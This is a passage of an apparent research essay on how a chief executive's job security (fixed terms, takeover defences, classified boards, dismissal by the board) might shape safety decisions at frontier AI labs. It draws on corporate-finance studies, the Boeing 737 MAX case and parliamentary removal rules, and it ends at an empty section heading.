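As a renewable term nears its end, the reappointment vote can bring back the pressure for quick results. The chief executive may also start a risky project to seem indispensable, according to *How CEO Security Affects Investment Strategies*, a strategy+business summary of a 2011 working paper by Moqi Xu. At a lab, that project might be an unusually ambitious training run. Xu found that fixed-term contracts encouraged R&D and capital spending, but only up to a point.

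Research on *career horizon*, the time a chief executive has left before retirement, gives mixed results. *Horizon problem and firm innovation* (Cho and Kim, 2017) used ten years of data on 681 US companies and found fewer breakthrough innovations under chief executives with short career horizons. *CEO career horizon and innovation* (Joo, Georgakakis and Sidhu) instead describes a U-shaped relationship, with higher innovation when retirement is far away or close, and links the rise near retirement to a concern for legacy.

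Some chief executives who want to leave a legacy might be willing to delay a dangerous model, while others might want to be remembered for building the most capable one. The findings on retirement may not apply to a chief executive of 45 whose contract is about to expire.

Pay could give a departing leader a reason to consider what happens after they leave. *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short‐Termism* analyzes contracts that keep paying chief executives after they retire and include clawbacks, which let the company take money back. A lab could withhold some of its chief executive's pay for several years and cancel it if a model launched in the last year of the term caused serious harm. This would do little about harms that appear after the pay is released.

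### Protection from hostile takeovers

Much more research concerns hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its board's wishes. *Playing It Safe* (2014) notes that the buyer usually replaces the manager. A chief executive is therefore safer in a company that is hard to take over. These studies bear only indirectly on dismissal by a board, because a defence against buyers does not stop the company's own directors from removing the chief executive.

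In the 1980s, many US states passed business combination laws, which stopped a hostile buyer from merging with the company or selling its assets for three to five years unless the board had approved the buyer beforehand. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) used these laws to study how managers behave when takeovers threaten them less.

Their method relied on the fact that a company can be incorporated in one state and have its factories in another. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, for example, they could compare two factories in New York, one owned by a Delaware company and the other by a California company. Both factories faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company gained protection. The data covered US manufacturing from 1976 to 1995 and contained 224,188 observations, each for one factory in one year.

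After the laws passed, production workers' wages rose by about 1 percent at protected companies and white-collar wages by about 4 percent. The companies closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones, and their overall size did not change significantly. Productivity declined and the return on capital fell by nearly 1 percent. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that protected managers may care more about avoiding difficult decisions and conflict with their workers than about expanding their companies.

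Complacency of this kind could help or harm safety. A chief executive who wants a quiet life may be in no hurry to beat rivals, which would leave more time for testing. But that executive also avoids difficult decisions, such as stopping a training run and explaining it to investors.

Competition may prevent some of the complacency that job protection can cause. Giroud and Mueller, in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that operating performance fell significantly after states passed antitakeover laws, but only in industries with weak competition. Frontier labs compete hard, so a protected chief executive would probably not stay complacent for long.

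*Antitakeover provisions and investment in mergers and acquisitions* (Carline and Gogineni, 2021) also tested the quiet life, with a different result. It found that managers with more protection bought fewer companies, but that their purchases were more likely to benefit stockholders and to be personally risky for the managers. Managers who only wanted to avoid trouble would not have chosen the riskier deals.

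### The dispute over patents

Atanassov (2013), in *Do Hostile Takeovers Stifle Innovation?*, found that companies incorporated in states that passed antitakeover laws went on to produce fewer patents, and that other inventors cited each patent less often. Most of the decline came two or more years after a law passed, which he took as a sign that the law had caused it. On this evidence, protecting managers from takeovers makes them less willing to invest in uncertain research, or less effective at it.

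In *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments* (2015), Karpoff and Wittry challenged this whole line of research. The studies assume that companies had little protection from takeovers in the years before a business combination law. But 38 states had very strict takeover laws until the US Supreme Court effectively struck them down in 1982. In a standard database, about 90 percent of the companies covered by business combination laws had previously been covered by one of these older laws. A study that begins in 1976 may therefore be comparing two periods of strong protection.

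Some companies also lobbied for the laws, often because they expected a takeover bid. If such a company later did badly, the cause might be the trouble that led it to lobby rather than the law. When Karpoff and Wittry repeated Atanassov's test and accounted for other state laws and important court rulings, the link between business combination laws and patents disappeared, except among the few companies that had lobbied.

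The new result still didn't favor protection. Companies produced fewer patents under a different type of law, which strengthened a board's right to use a *poison pill*. A pill lets other stockholders buy new shares very cheaply if anyone acquires a large stake, typically 10 to 20 percent, without the board's approval. This makes a takeover ruinously expensive for the buyer. Cremers, Sepe and colleagues (2026), in *Poison Pills in the Shadow of the Law*, call pills some of the most powerful takeover defenses.

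Karpoff and Wittry also reran tests of seven other outcomes, such as return on assets and debt, and found that business combination laws no longer had a significant effect on four of them. At companies that already had their own takeover defences, the laws had no significant effect on any of the seven. The reruns did not cover the factory closures and wages in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, so they cast more doubt on its method than on its results. Baker later applied newer statistical methods to the state laws and found little evidence of any consistent effect.

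If protection matters, a little might be worse than none or a lot. In *Corporate Governance and Innovation*, Sapra, Subramanian and Subramanian found the most innovation where takeovers were easy or where the law effectively prevented them, and less in between. But they relied on the same state laws, so Karpoff and Wittry's objections apply to their study too.

Chemmanur and Tian (2018), in *Do Antitakeover Provisions Spur Corporate Innovation?*, studied takeover defences that companies had adopted themselves, rather than state laws, in a sample of 3,474 listed companies between 1990 and 2006. Each additional defence was associated with roughly 9 percent more patents the following year. This could be only because innovative companies are more likely to adopt defences, so Chemmanur and Tian then examined close stockholder votes.

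In these votes, stockholders decided whether to recommend that a company drop one of its defences. A company where 51 percent of the votes favored the proposal is probably much like one where 49 percent did, and chance largely determines the outcome of such a close vote. Over the next three years, companies where the proposal narrowly passed produced fewer patents, with fewer citations, than companies where it narrowly failed. Protection therefore seems to have increased innovation, the opposite of Atanassov's finding.

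The votes were not binding, so passing a proposal put pressure on managers to drop a defence, and they may have reacted to that pressure as well as to any loss of protection. Close votes are also rare and atypical. Still, this is a better test than simply comparing companies that have many defences with companies that have few. The effect was larger in competitive markets and where outsiders knew less about the company, conditions that fit a frontier lab fairly well.

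### Classified boards and company value

A classified board, also called a staggered board, makes a poison pill much more powerful. A hostile buyer facing a pill can ask stockholders to elect new directors who will cancel it, which takes only weeks in many companies. If the board is classified, the buyer needs two annual elections. Institutional investors have campaigned against classified boards, and the number of S&P 500 companies with one fell from 300 in 2000 to 54 in 2020 (Daines, Li and Wang, 2021, *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?*).

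Early research tended to support the investors, because companies with classified boards had lower market values than otherwise similar companies. *Staggered Boards and Firm Value, Revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2013 draft), which covered 1978 to 2011, suggested that companies with low values were more likely to adopt a classified board, rather than that the boards lowered their value. Among companies followed over time, value rose after a company adopted a classified board and fell after it gave one up.

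Cremers, Litov and Sepe were more cautious in the published version, *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited* (2017). They found no evidence that classified boards reduced value in general, and found a positive association between them and value in companies that innovate or depend heavily on long-term relationships, such as those with suppliers. They argue that a classified board helps a company commit to long-term projects.

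Critics replied that following the same company for decades doesn't remove the selection problem, because the company itself changes. *Settling the Staggered Board* repeated the 2017 method on data from 1991 to 2013 and got similar results. It then split the sample into two shorter periods, so that each company had less time to change, and found no significant effect on value. Many large companies also gave up classified boards in the 2000s, when their values were already declining, which could make doing so look harmful.

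A Massachusetts law of 1990 helps avoid some of these problems because it imposed classified boards on companies that had not chosen them. BTR, a British industrial group, had made a hostile offer of $75 a share for Norton, a Massachusetts manufacturer. Norton's managers persuaded the state to protect every company incorporated there, and the governor signed the law about a month after the bid. Less than two weeks later, Norton agreed to sell itself to a French company for a higher price.

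Daines and colleagues compared 57 companies affected by the law with 114 similar companies incorporated elsewhere, from 1984 to 1997. They measured value by Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. At the affected companies, Q rose by an average of 14.3 percent over the seven years after the law, enough to take a company from 1.6, about the average before the law, to 1.8. These companies also invested more in R&D and equipment, obtained more and better patents, and became more profitable.

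The gains came mainly from young or research-intensive companies, especially those that Wall Street analysts followed. This fits Stein's argument that investors' attention to current earnings can discourage long-term investment they cannot see. If takeover pressure had been disciplining managers, companies under more scrutiny should not have gained more from protection.

There are reasons to be cautious about the result. About half of the affected companies were in information technology, which grew quickly in the 1990s, although the study matched companies by industry and stopped before the height of the dot-com boom. In 2017, Cremers and his coauthors also studied the Massachusetts law and found that value rose on average among the state's companies, but not specifically among those the law affected.

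### Companies that choose their own protection

The studies disagree partly because they measure different protections. Some use a state law that many companies hardly needed, which is a weak test of protection, while others look at classified boards, which can delay a change of control by a year or more. The results also depend on the type of company. Chemmanur and Tian found that takeover defences raised value only at companies that innovated intensively and lowered it at the rest, the great majority. Daines and colleagues similarly found that classified boards were associated with lower value at mature companies.

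Selection can bias the results in either direction. A struggling company may adopt defences because it fears a takeover, which makes the defences look harmful. Protection may also look helpful because talented founders have the bargaining power to demand it before their companies go public. Google and Facebook would probably have innovated a great deal with ordinary shares, so their success is weak evidence of what their founders' extra votes contributed.

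Frontier labs have the same problem. Anthropic planned a classified board for itself, and any later caution there might be due to the people who chose that structure rather than to the structure itself. It is also unclear which companies in these studies a lab resembles. Labs are young, spend heavily on research and are hard for outsiders to evaluate, like the companies that gained most in Massachusetts. But the average company in that study was small, and earlier research that Daines and colleagues cite found classified boards harmful mainly at companies worth more than about $1 billion.

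## Removal by board vote in companies

Almost any American board can dismiss its chief executive at its next meeting, but few do so in a given year. Those that do are mostly reacting to poor recent results.

### How often boards dismiss chief executives

Boards at the 500 largest US companies forced out about 2 percent of their chief executives each year between 1970 and 2006, according to Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired?* (2011). The figure comes from the economist Lucian Taylor, who thought it was probably an underestimate.

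Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, modeled a board that gradually learns how able its chief executive is and pays a cost to replace them. He estimated that the model matches the low rate of actual dismissals only if the average board behaves as if replacing the chief executive would cost stockholders at least $200 million.

Taylor estimates that most of the perceived cost of dismissing a chief executive reflects directors' entrenchment rather than a real cost to stockholders. Directors may be friends with the chief executive, or may worry that a dismissal would endanger their own seats and their chances of joining other boards. The model predicts that stockholder value would rise by 3 percent if directors stopped acting on this perceived cost. But Taylor infers directors' reluctance from how rarely they dismiss chief executives. If boards keep some chief executives because they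 know something good about them that the results don't show, the model could count good judgment as entrenchment.

Open dismissals may also be only a small share of the departures that boards cause. A 61-year-old chief executive might announce their retirement after two bad years because the directors have made clear that they want someone else. In *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen (2020) therefore estimated how many departures would not have happened if the company had done well, rather than sorting departures into forced and voluntary. Their main sample covers 2,977 US companies from 1993 to 2011, with 2,727 changes of chief executive.

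In the tenth of companies with the best share returns, about 7.7 percent of chief executives left each year. Jenter and Lewellen assumed that these departures had nothing to do with performance and would happen at the same rate in any company. In the worst tenth, about 18.7 percent left. If P is the departure rate in a group of companies and P₀ is the rate in the best tenth, the chance that poor performance causes a departure is

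(P − P₀)/(1 − P₀)

For the worst tenth, the result is (0.187 − 0.077)/(1 − 0.077), or about 12 percent a year. Dividing by 1 − 0.077 accounts for people who would have left that year anyway.

Across all companies, an average of 4.4 percent of chief executives a year leave because of poor performance, which is 38 percent of all departures. Under a second method, which allows for some performance-related departures even at very successful companies, the share is 55 percent. Under a standard method that relies on press reports, age and timing, only 2.8 percent of chief executives a year are classified as forced out. Jenter and Lewellen's figures are higher partly because they include people who resigned over poor performance without any pressure from the board. Even so, roughly seven in eight chief executives in the worst-performing tenth get through the year without losing their jobs over performance.

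Departures have risen since then. *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes*, by the executive search firm Russell Reynolds Associates, counts 234 chief executives who left companies in the world's main stock indexes in 2025, a record and 16 percent more than in 2024. A record 32 resigned within a year of a campaign by activist investors. At technology companies, however, departures fell from 40 to 20. One of the firm's consultants explained that many technology boards did not want to change leaders while so much money was flowing in and so much else was changing. The directors of a frontier lab might well be reluctant for the same reasons.

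Most of these departures were probably not dismissals. StrongYes, a website that summarises Russell Reynolds' data, puts board-led removals at 9 percent of the total, although the firm's own report doesn't give that figure. Earlier studies typically classified 13 to 21 percent of departures as forced, but their definitions may differ.

The link between departures and poor returns may also have weakened in 2025. OAIMA's *Why CEO Turnover Is Rising in 2025* (2025), a trade association's summary of new research, reports that among S&P 500 companies in the bottom quarter for stockholder returns, 14 percent of chief executives left, compared with 12 percent in the other three quarters. A year earlier the figures were 18 and 7 percent. The bottom quarter has about 125 companies, so the drop from 18 to 14 percent means about five fewer departures. Most of the change came from the other three quarters,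 where departures rose from about 26 to 45, and many of those may have been planned successions.

### What boards react to

Boards judge their chief executives mainly on the last few years. In Jenter and Lewellen's data, share returns from three years earlier had about a third as much influence on departures as the most recent year's returns, and returns from four or more years earlier had almost none. This can be sensible if the job changes so quickly that old results are a poor guide to how well someone would do it now.

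If a safety delay hurt a lab's share price, the risk of the board removing its chief executive would therefore be highest over the next year or two. That risk would mostly have passed after four years, but the delay's benefit might take longer to appear.

Boards reacted about as strongly to recent returns in a chief executive's tenth year as in the second, so a good record offers less protection than one might expect. Founders were no safer than other chief executives, at least under a rough definition that counted anyone in charge when the company first appeared in financial databases. About 7.9 percent of founders left each year because of poor performance, compared with 6.9 percent of other chief executives, a difference that could be due to chance.

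Boards also dismiss chief executives for downturns they did not cause. Jenter and Kanaan, in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, examined 1,590 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2001. When an industry's performance fell from the top quarter of its usual range to the bottom quarter, the chance that a company in that industry would force out its chief executive rose by about 50 percent. A lab's chief executive who delayed a model just before investors lost interest in AI might lose the job over a slump that the delay did not cause.

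Misconduct makes dismissal more likely, but perhaps only when results are poor too. Jenter and Lewellen followed 412 chief executives who were in office at the end of a period of misconduct, such as false accounting or backdating of stock options, that later came to light. On average, 21 percent left in each of the next five years, compared with 12 percent in other years. With share returns held constant, recent misconduct raised the chance of a performance-related departure from about 6 to 16 percent a year. But they found no significant increase at companies with very high returns, and concluded that boards seem willing to forgive misconduct if the company is doing well enough.

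That conclusion is tentative because few companies combine a scandal with very high returns. There are also exceptions, such as Hewlett-Packard, whose directors forced out Mark Hurd for ethics violations, a decision Fortune called courageous. The study covered only financial misconduct, but if boards treat neglect of safety the same way, the chief executive of a lab whose revenue doubles every year could refuse to give the testers their three months with little fear of dismissal.

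### How safety information reaches a board

A lab's directors receive regular revenue figures and can tell from the news whether a model launched on time, but most of what they learn about safety comes from the chief executive or people who report to the chief executive. Testers write up their findings, a manager shortens them, and the chief executive decides how much of the summary the directors need. The directors can end up with a milder version even if nobody lies. In the worst case, the chief executive deliberately withholds information, which is roughly what OpenAI's board accused Altman of when it dismissed him in 2023.

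Directors who cannot see a lab's testing have to wait for a public incident. Suppose 60 labs have careless chief executives and 140 have careful ones, and that the chance of a public incident in a year is 10 percent under a careless leader and 5 percent under a careful one. On average, 6 careless leaders and 7 careful ones would have an incident that year. The true rates may differ, but careful leaders will still have some incidents.

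Boards that dismiss their chief executive after any incident would remove six of the 60 careless leaders and seven careful ones, so more than half of the dismissals would be mistakes. The boards would also act only after the harm had occurred.

A board that waits for incidents also weakens its threat of dismissal. If the safety-minded board in the earlier worked example learns of a refusal only when an incident follows, and one refusal in ten leads to an incident, refusing the delay adds 0.01 to the chance of dismissal, while accepting it still adds 0.02. Accepting is now more likely to get the leader dismissed, even though the board cares about safety. The indifferent leader's figure falls from 8 to −1, so they refuse the delay.

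### Earnings targets and injuries at work

The closest evidence on financial pressure and physical safety comes from ordinary workplaces. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied companies trying to meet stock market analysts' quarterly earnings forecasts. Even a small miss can sharply lower a company's share price. When eBay fell one cent short for the last quarter of 2004, its shares dropped 22 percent.

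Caskey and Ozel used injury records that the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), collected between 2002 and 2011. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the data covered 868 companies and more than 35,000 observations, each for one workplace in one year. Caskey and Ozel compared companies that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents with companies that missed it or beat it by more. Companies that narrowly met or beat the forecast are the most likely to have strained to reach it.

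The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees at the companies that narrowly succeeded and 3.69 at the rest. After accounting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel put the gap at roughly 12 percent in their summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Injuries were higher where these companies had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and where each employee was producing more. This fits Stein's prediction about investments that outsiders can't see.

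The gap was smaller where injuries had worse consequences for managers: in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries led to higher insurance costs, and at companies that relied on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. At a lab, a large customer that insisted on seeing test results might have a similar effect without changing the chief executive's tenure.

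Companies that just meet their forecasts may differ from others in ways that the study's data don't capture. Companies also don't report safety spending separately, so Caskey and Ozel had to infer it from broader costs. On the other hand, the true effect of the pressure could be larger, because the comparison group includes companies that just missed their forecasts, whose managers may have pushed their workers equally hard. The study also doesn't isolate the threat of dismissal, since a chief executive who fears missing a forecast may be thinking about a bonus or the value of their own shares.

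Closer supervision doesn't necessarily help. In a 2020 paper described by UCLA Anderson Review, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found fewer violations at workplaces that executives could easily reach from headquarters, but the pattern reversed when managers were under pressure to meet earnings forecasts. A board that pays more attention to its chief executive could similarly make a lab safer or less safe, depending on what the directors ask about.

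### Injuries after private equity buyouts

In a private equity buyout, an investment firm buys a whole company, usually with a lot of borrowed money. A listed company then leaves the stock market and no longer has quarterly forecasts to meet. The new owner controls the board and can generally replace the chief executive at will. If easy dismissal by a profit-seeking owner were enough to make managers neglect safety, injuries should rise after a buyout.

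Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied buyouts of listed US companies between 1997 and 2007. They matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry without a buyout, and compared injury rates over the four years before and after. Relative to the matched workplaces, annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees, or 11 to 15 percent of the earlier rate. For an average workplace of 448 people, that means three or four fewer injuries a year.

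The fall began in the second year, which is plausible if changes to working practices take time to have an effect. It seems to be real rather than a change in companies' reporting, because OSHA's inspectors also found violations less often at these workplaces. Job cuts don't explain it well, since they were concentrated in workplaces where injuries were already rare.

Cohn and colleagues found larger falls at companies that many analysts had followed and whose institutional investors traded often. This fits the idea that leaving the stock market relieved managers of short-term pressure, but Cohn and colleagues call this conclusion speculative because those companies may have been unusual in other ways.

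The results give little evidence that dismissing the chief executive makes a company safer. Injuries fell less where the new owner had replaced the chief executive, and replacing the chair or adding directors made no visible difference. But owners may replace the chief executive mainly at the most troubled companies, where safety is harder to improve. In interviews, executives often said that the new owners collected and monitored more information, sometimes including safety records.

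A buyout changes ownership, debt, pay and oversight all at once, so this study, like Caskey and Ozel's, can't isolate the effect of the threat of dismissal. The owners also had a financial reason to reduce injuries. Companies whose injury rates fell more were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell. A lab's owners might gain much less from preventing harm that would fall mainly on the public.

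### Boeing and Dennis Muilenburg

Boeing's board dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, on December 23, 2019. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, the first off Indonesia in October 2018 and the second in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, automated flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Regulators around the world grounded the model within days of the second crash.

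Boeing's board kept Muilenburg as chief executive for nearly fourteen months after the first crash. It removed him as chairman in October 2019, but in early November the new chairman, David Calhoun, said publicly that the board believed Muilenburg had done everything right. By late December, the US aviation regulator had criticized Boeing's timetable for returning the aircraft to service, and Boeing had announced that it would suspend production. The board then replaced Muilenburg with Calhoun, saying that a new leader was needed to restore confidence in the company.

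Boeing stockholders later sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. They alleged that before the crashes no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and that managers were not required to report to the board on it regularly. In 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the main claim to proceed. The case settled for $237.5 million, so the allegations were never tested at trial. If they were accurate, the directors had little chance of noticing a problem with the software before the first crash, so their power to dismiss Muilenburg was no help in addressing it until then.

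Muilenburg shared responsibility for the aircraft with his predecessor, James McNerney, under whom Boeing launched the 737 MAX program in 2011. Muilenburg took over in 2015, two years before US regulators certified the aircraft. McNerney had retired by the time of the crashes, so the board could no longer dismiss him. If a board acts only after harm appears, a chief executive who expects to leave before then has little reason to fear dismissal.

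The dismissal might still deter some behavior. Later chief executives of aircraft makers know that they can be fired over a fatal design fault, and they may respond faster to a first accident. They also know that Muilenburg received no severance pay but left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits. A lab's chief executive could draw a similar lesson about failures traceable to a particular model. For the largest risks, such as losing control of an AI system, a board that waited for the first accident might have no chance to prevent a second.

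### Replacing a careless leader

Dismissing a leader puts someone else in charge, so a board's power to remove can affect safety decisions even when the threat of removal does not. This matters most with leaders who would not respond to any threat, such as a founder who sincerely believes that the testers are wrong. A board that can dismiss such a founder at will has a chance of finding a more careful successor.

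How much this helps depends on what the board knows. Suppose that testers at the 200 labs can report directly to the board when a chief executive dismisses a serious warning. Over a year, the boards receive such reports on 80 percent of the careless leaders and, because testers sometimes exaggerate or misjudge, on 10 percent of the careful ones. Suppose also that boards are no better at choosing successors than before, so 30 percent of the replacements are careless too.

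| What the boards do | Careless leaders dismissed | Careful leaders dismissed | Careless leaders in office afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss nobody, as with a fixed term | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Dismiss after a public incident | 6 | 7 | about 58 |
| Dismiss after a report from testers | 48 | 14 | about 31 |

Boards that wait for incidents do hardly better than boards that cannot dismiss anyone. Boards with their own information roughly halve the number of careless leaders in a year, and they can act before any harm occurs. They also dismiss twice as many careful leaders by mistake, some of whom would have had good reasons to overrule a nervous tester. A board could reduce these mistakes by investigating each report before voting.

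The table applies only if boards want careful leaders. Directors who care mostly about revenue would probably ignore the reports, and might replace a cautious chief executive with a careless one. A new leader also inherits the company's habits. In January 2024, four years after Calhoun took over at Boeing, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and within three months he announced that he would leave.

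Direct access to the board helps little if testers are afraid to use it. In another paper, from 2021, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that workers made more safety complaints where unemployment benefits were higher, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The likely reason is that they had less to lose if their employer retaliated. At a lab where the chief executive can fire testers at will, letting only the board dismiss the head of testing could do more to get warnings to the directors than any change to the chief executive's own tenure.

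## What parliaments and independent public offices show

Governments have long used both removable leaders and fixed terms. A prime minister stays in office only while a majority of parliament is willing to keep them there. James Callaghan's British government lost a confidence vote in March 1979 by 311 votes to 310 and had to call an election. A president usually serves a fixed term, which the legislature can cut short only by impeachment, normally for serious wrongdoing. A chief executive whom the board can remove at will is in roughly the same position as a prime minister, and one with a fixed term is in roughly the same position as a president.

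### Who corresponds to whom

| In government | At a lab | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Stockholders, or the trust or nonprofit that chooses the directors | Most people exposed to the risk have no vote |
| Legislature | Board of directors | A board is small, meets in private and has no opposition party |
| Cabinet | Senior executives | Executives can leave for a rival and take their knowledge with them |
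| Prime minister | Chief executive removable at will | Directors who dismiss a chief executive don't have to face an election |
| President | Chief executive with a fixed term | Investors can withhold money before the term ends |

A government collects taxes whether or not people like its leader, but a lab has to keep raising money from investors. A ministry also keeps its civil servants when a minister resigns, whereas much of a lab's research team might be working for a competitor a month after its research chief resigns. Staff and investors therefore have some power over a lab's leader even if they have no vote, and a fixed term doesn't remove that power.

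The public's lack of a vote on a lab's directors matters even more for safety decisions. In a democracy, most of the people a bad decision would harm can eventually vote against whoever made it. If a lab's model helped somebody attack a hospital's computers, the patients would have had no say in choosing the lab's directors. Evidence that elections make politicians serve the public is therefore only weak evidence that a board would make a chief executive do so.

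### Fixed terms and deadlock

The best-known case against fixed terms is *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990) by the political scientist Juan Linz. He argued that a fixed term is too rigid. If a president proves incompetent or loses all support, the country has to wait for the next election or find grounds for impeachment, while a parliament can replace a prime minister without a constitutional crisis. Also, because voters elect the president and the legislature separately, each can claim to speak for the people when the two disagree. No democratic principle settles which should win, and Linz feared that the army might intervene to settle the dispute.

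He also thought a limited term could make presidents hasty. A president who can't run again may spend money unwisely to finish a grand project before leaving office, much as a departing chief executive might start an overambitious training run.

A lab with a careless chief executive on a fixed term would face the same rigidity. Rival mandates are mostly not a problem for labs, because the board normally appoints the chief executive. They could arise where a founder holds most of the stockholders' votes but a trust elects the directors, since each side could then claim to represent the company.

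Presidential democracies have broken down more often than parliamentary ones. *Form of Democratic Government and Economic Outcomes* (2006) gives the probability that a democracy would break down between 1946 and 2002 as 0.0171 for parliamentary systems and 0.0416 for presidential ones. These look like yearly rates, which would mean average lifetimes of about 58 and 24 years.

José Antonio Cheibub, another political scientist, accepts the difference but thinks history explains it. Democracies that follow military dictatorships are fragile under any constitution, and presidential democracies are more likely to have followed one. He concludes that presidential systems can be as stable as parliamentary ones. He also tested Linz's mechanism and found that neither divided government nor deadlock made democracies more likely to fail, according to *Presidentialism and democratic performance*, adambrown.info's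 reading notes on one of his chapters.

Cheibub's explanation may not account for the whole gap. *Democracy and Development* (2000), which he wrote with Adam Przeworski and others, had found that presidential democracies collapsed sooner even after allowing for the kind of dictatorship that preceded them. But his explanation at least makes the raw comparison a poor argument against fixed terms, because countries with presidents, like companies with classified boards, were different to begin with.

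Mainwaring and Shugart's *Juan Linz, Presidentialism, and Democracy* argues that even if Linz is broadly right, switching to a parliamentary system could make a country with very undisciplined parties harder to govern. Similarly, removal at will might work well with a board that agrees on what it wants, but a divided board could keep changing its mind about the chief executive.

### How a confidence vote can strengthen a leader

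The power to dismiss a leader doesn't always give the people who hold it more influence. In *Cohesion in Legislatures and the Vote of Confidence Procedure*, Daniel Diermeier and Timothy Feddersen (1998) asked why governing parties in parliaments vote together more reliably than parties in the US Congress. In their model, a governing coalition controls which proposals come to a vote, and its members expect future benefits from that control. If losing a vote brings down the government, they lose those benefits.

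Suppose a coalition member would gain 3 from defeating a particular bill and expects to gain 10 if the coalition survives. The member votes against the bill if defeating it has no other consequences, but votes for it if defeat would end the coalition, because 3 is less than 10. The prime minister can therefore pass a bill that many supporters dislike by making it a question of confidence.

A chief executive can do the same by threatening to resign if the board blocks a launch. Directors who would have supported three more months of testing must then decide whether that is worth losing the chief executive, and perhaps other senior staff. If they decide it isn't, the lab releases the model, even though the board could have dismissed the chief executive at any time. A cautious leader could use the same threat to press a commercially minded board to accept a delay.

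Directors may find a leader's threat to leave easier to resist than members of parliament do, since directors' careers don't usually depend on the leader staying in office. A fixed term would stop the board from dismissing the leader, but the leader could still threaten to leave.

### Germany's constructive vote of no confidence

Some systems let a majority remove the leader but make removal harder. Germany does this through the *constructive vote of no confidence*. Under Article 67 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, the Bundestag can vote out a chancellor only by electing a successor with a majority of all its members. At least 48 hours must pass between the motion and the vote. If the motion passes, the federal president must dismiss the chancellor and appoint the successor.

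The rule was a response to the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, where Communists and Nazis could vote together to bring down a government but would never have agreed on a new one.

In April 1972, the West German opposition leader Rainer Barzel tried to replace Chancellor Willy Brandt but got 247 votes, two short of the 249 he needed. It later emerged that East Germany's secret police had paid at least one opposition member to withhold his vote. Brandt kept his job but could no longer govern effectively. The next day, the Bundestag rejected his office's budget in a tied vote, and he needed an early election that November to win back a majority.

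The second attempt, in October 1982, succeeded. The Free Democrats, a small liberal party, had left Helmut Schmidt's coalition, and they joined the opposition to elect Helmut Kohl with 256 votes, seven more than he needed.

Article 67 therefore protects a leader only while the leader's opponents cannot agree on a successor. In the earlier worked example, a similar rule at a lab would lower the chance of dismissal both for refusing a safety delay and for accepting one. This would help a cautious leader under a commercially minded board, but it would weaken a safety-minded board's threat to dismiss a careless one.

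### The Conservative Party's threshold and immunity period

Britain's Conservative Party has made it harder to start a vote on its leader. For many years, 15 percent of its members of parliament (MPs) had to request a vote by writing to the chair of the 1922 Committee, which represents the party's MPs. A leader who won the secret ballot was safe from another for twelve months. After its election defeat in 2024, the party raised the threshold to a third, which meant 41 letters instead of 19 for its 121 remaining MPs.

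A threshold stops a handful of critics from forcing repeated votes. An immunity period might encourage a leader to accept costs that will fade within a year, such as lost sales from a three-month delay.

In practice, the immunity has protected leaders very little. Theresa May won her vote by 200 to 117 in December 2018 but announced her resignation the following May. Boris Johnson won by 211 to 148 in June 2022 but announced his resignation a month later, with eleven months of immunity left, after dozens of ministers and aides had quit. The votes may have hurt both leaders by showing how many of their own MPs wanted them gone.

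A lab's chief executive with a year's immunity from dismissal by the board could still be forced out, as Johnson was, if senior researchers resigned in protest.

### Randomly assigned terms in Argentina

The best evidence on whether a longer term changes behavior comes from a lottery in Argentina's Congress, which Dal Bó and Rossi (2011) studied in *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians*. Congress returned in December 1983 after seven years of dictatorship, and all 254 members of the lower house took office on the same day. Because the constitution required elections for half the seats every two years, half of the members had to serve two years instead of four. A draw in January 1984 decided which half.

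*Term Length and Political Performance* (2008), an earlier draft, compares the two groups over the two years they served together. Members with four-year terms attended 3 percent more floor sessions and about 12 percent more committee sessions. They signed 14 to 19 percent more committee bills, and about twice as many of the bills they introduced became law. They also introduced more bills and gave more speeches, but these differences were less certain.

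Dal Bó and Rossi found no clear sign that campaigning by members with short terms explained the gap. It did not clearly widen as the election approached, nor was it clearly larger for members from distant provinces, who had to travel further. The gap also lasted beyond the first few months, which suggests that it was not merely due to disappointment at drawing a short term.

Dal Bó and Rossi favor the explanation that a longer term gives politicians time to benefit from their work. Bills took an average of 327 days to pass after being introduced, and only a quarter of the members won re-election. The gap in work between members with long and short terms was smaller for those high on their party's list of candidates, who could expect to stay in Congress anyway. A second lottery gave 71 senators terms of two, four or six years. In the first two years, before either group was campaigning, senators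 with six-year terms did more than those with four-year terms.

Safety research that takes three years to produce anything useful may look more worthwhile to a chief executive with a five-year term than to one who could be removed within months. A fixed term would probably make little difference to a founder who already feels secure, as was the case for members high on the party lists.

But the study measures how hard politicians worked, not whether they made unpopular decisions. Few voters object when a politician attends more committee meetings, while delaying a release can annoy investors and customers immediately. A chief executive could also put the extra effort into making models more capable. The terms in the lotteries ranged from two to six years, so the results don't show how leaders who can stay indefinitely would behave.

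### Governors in their last term

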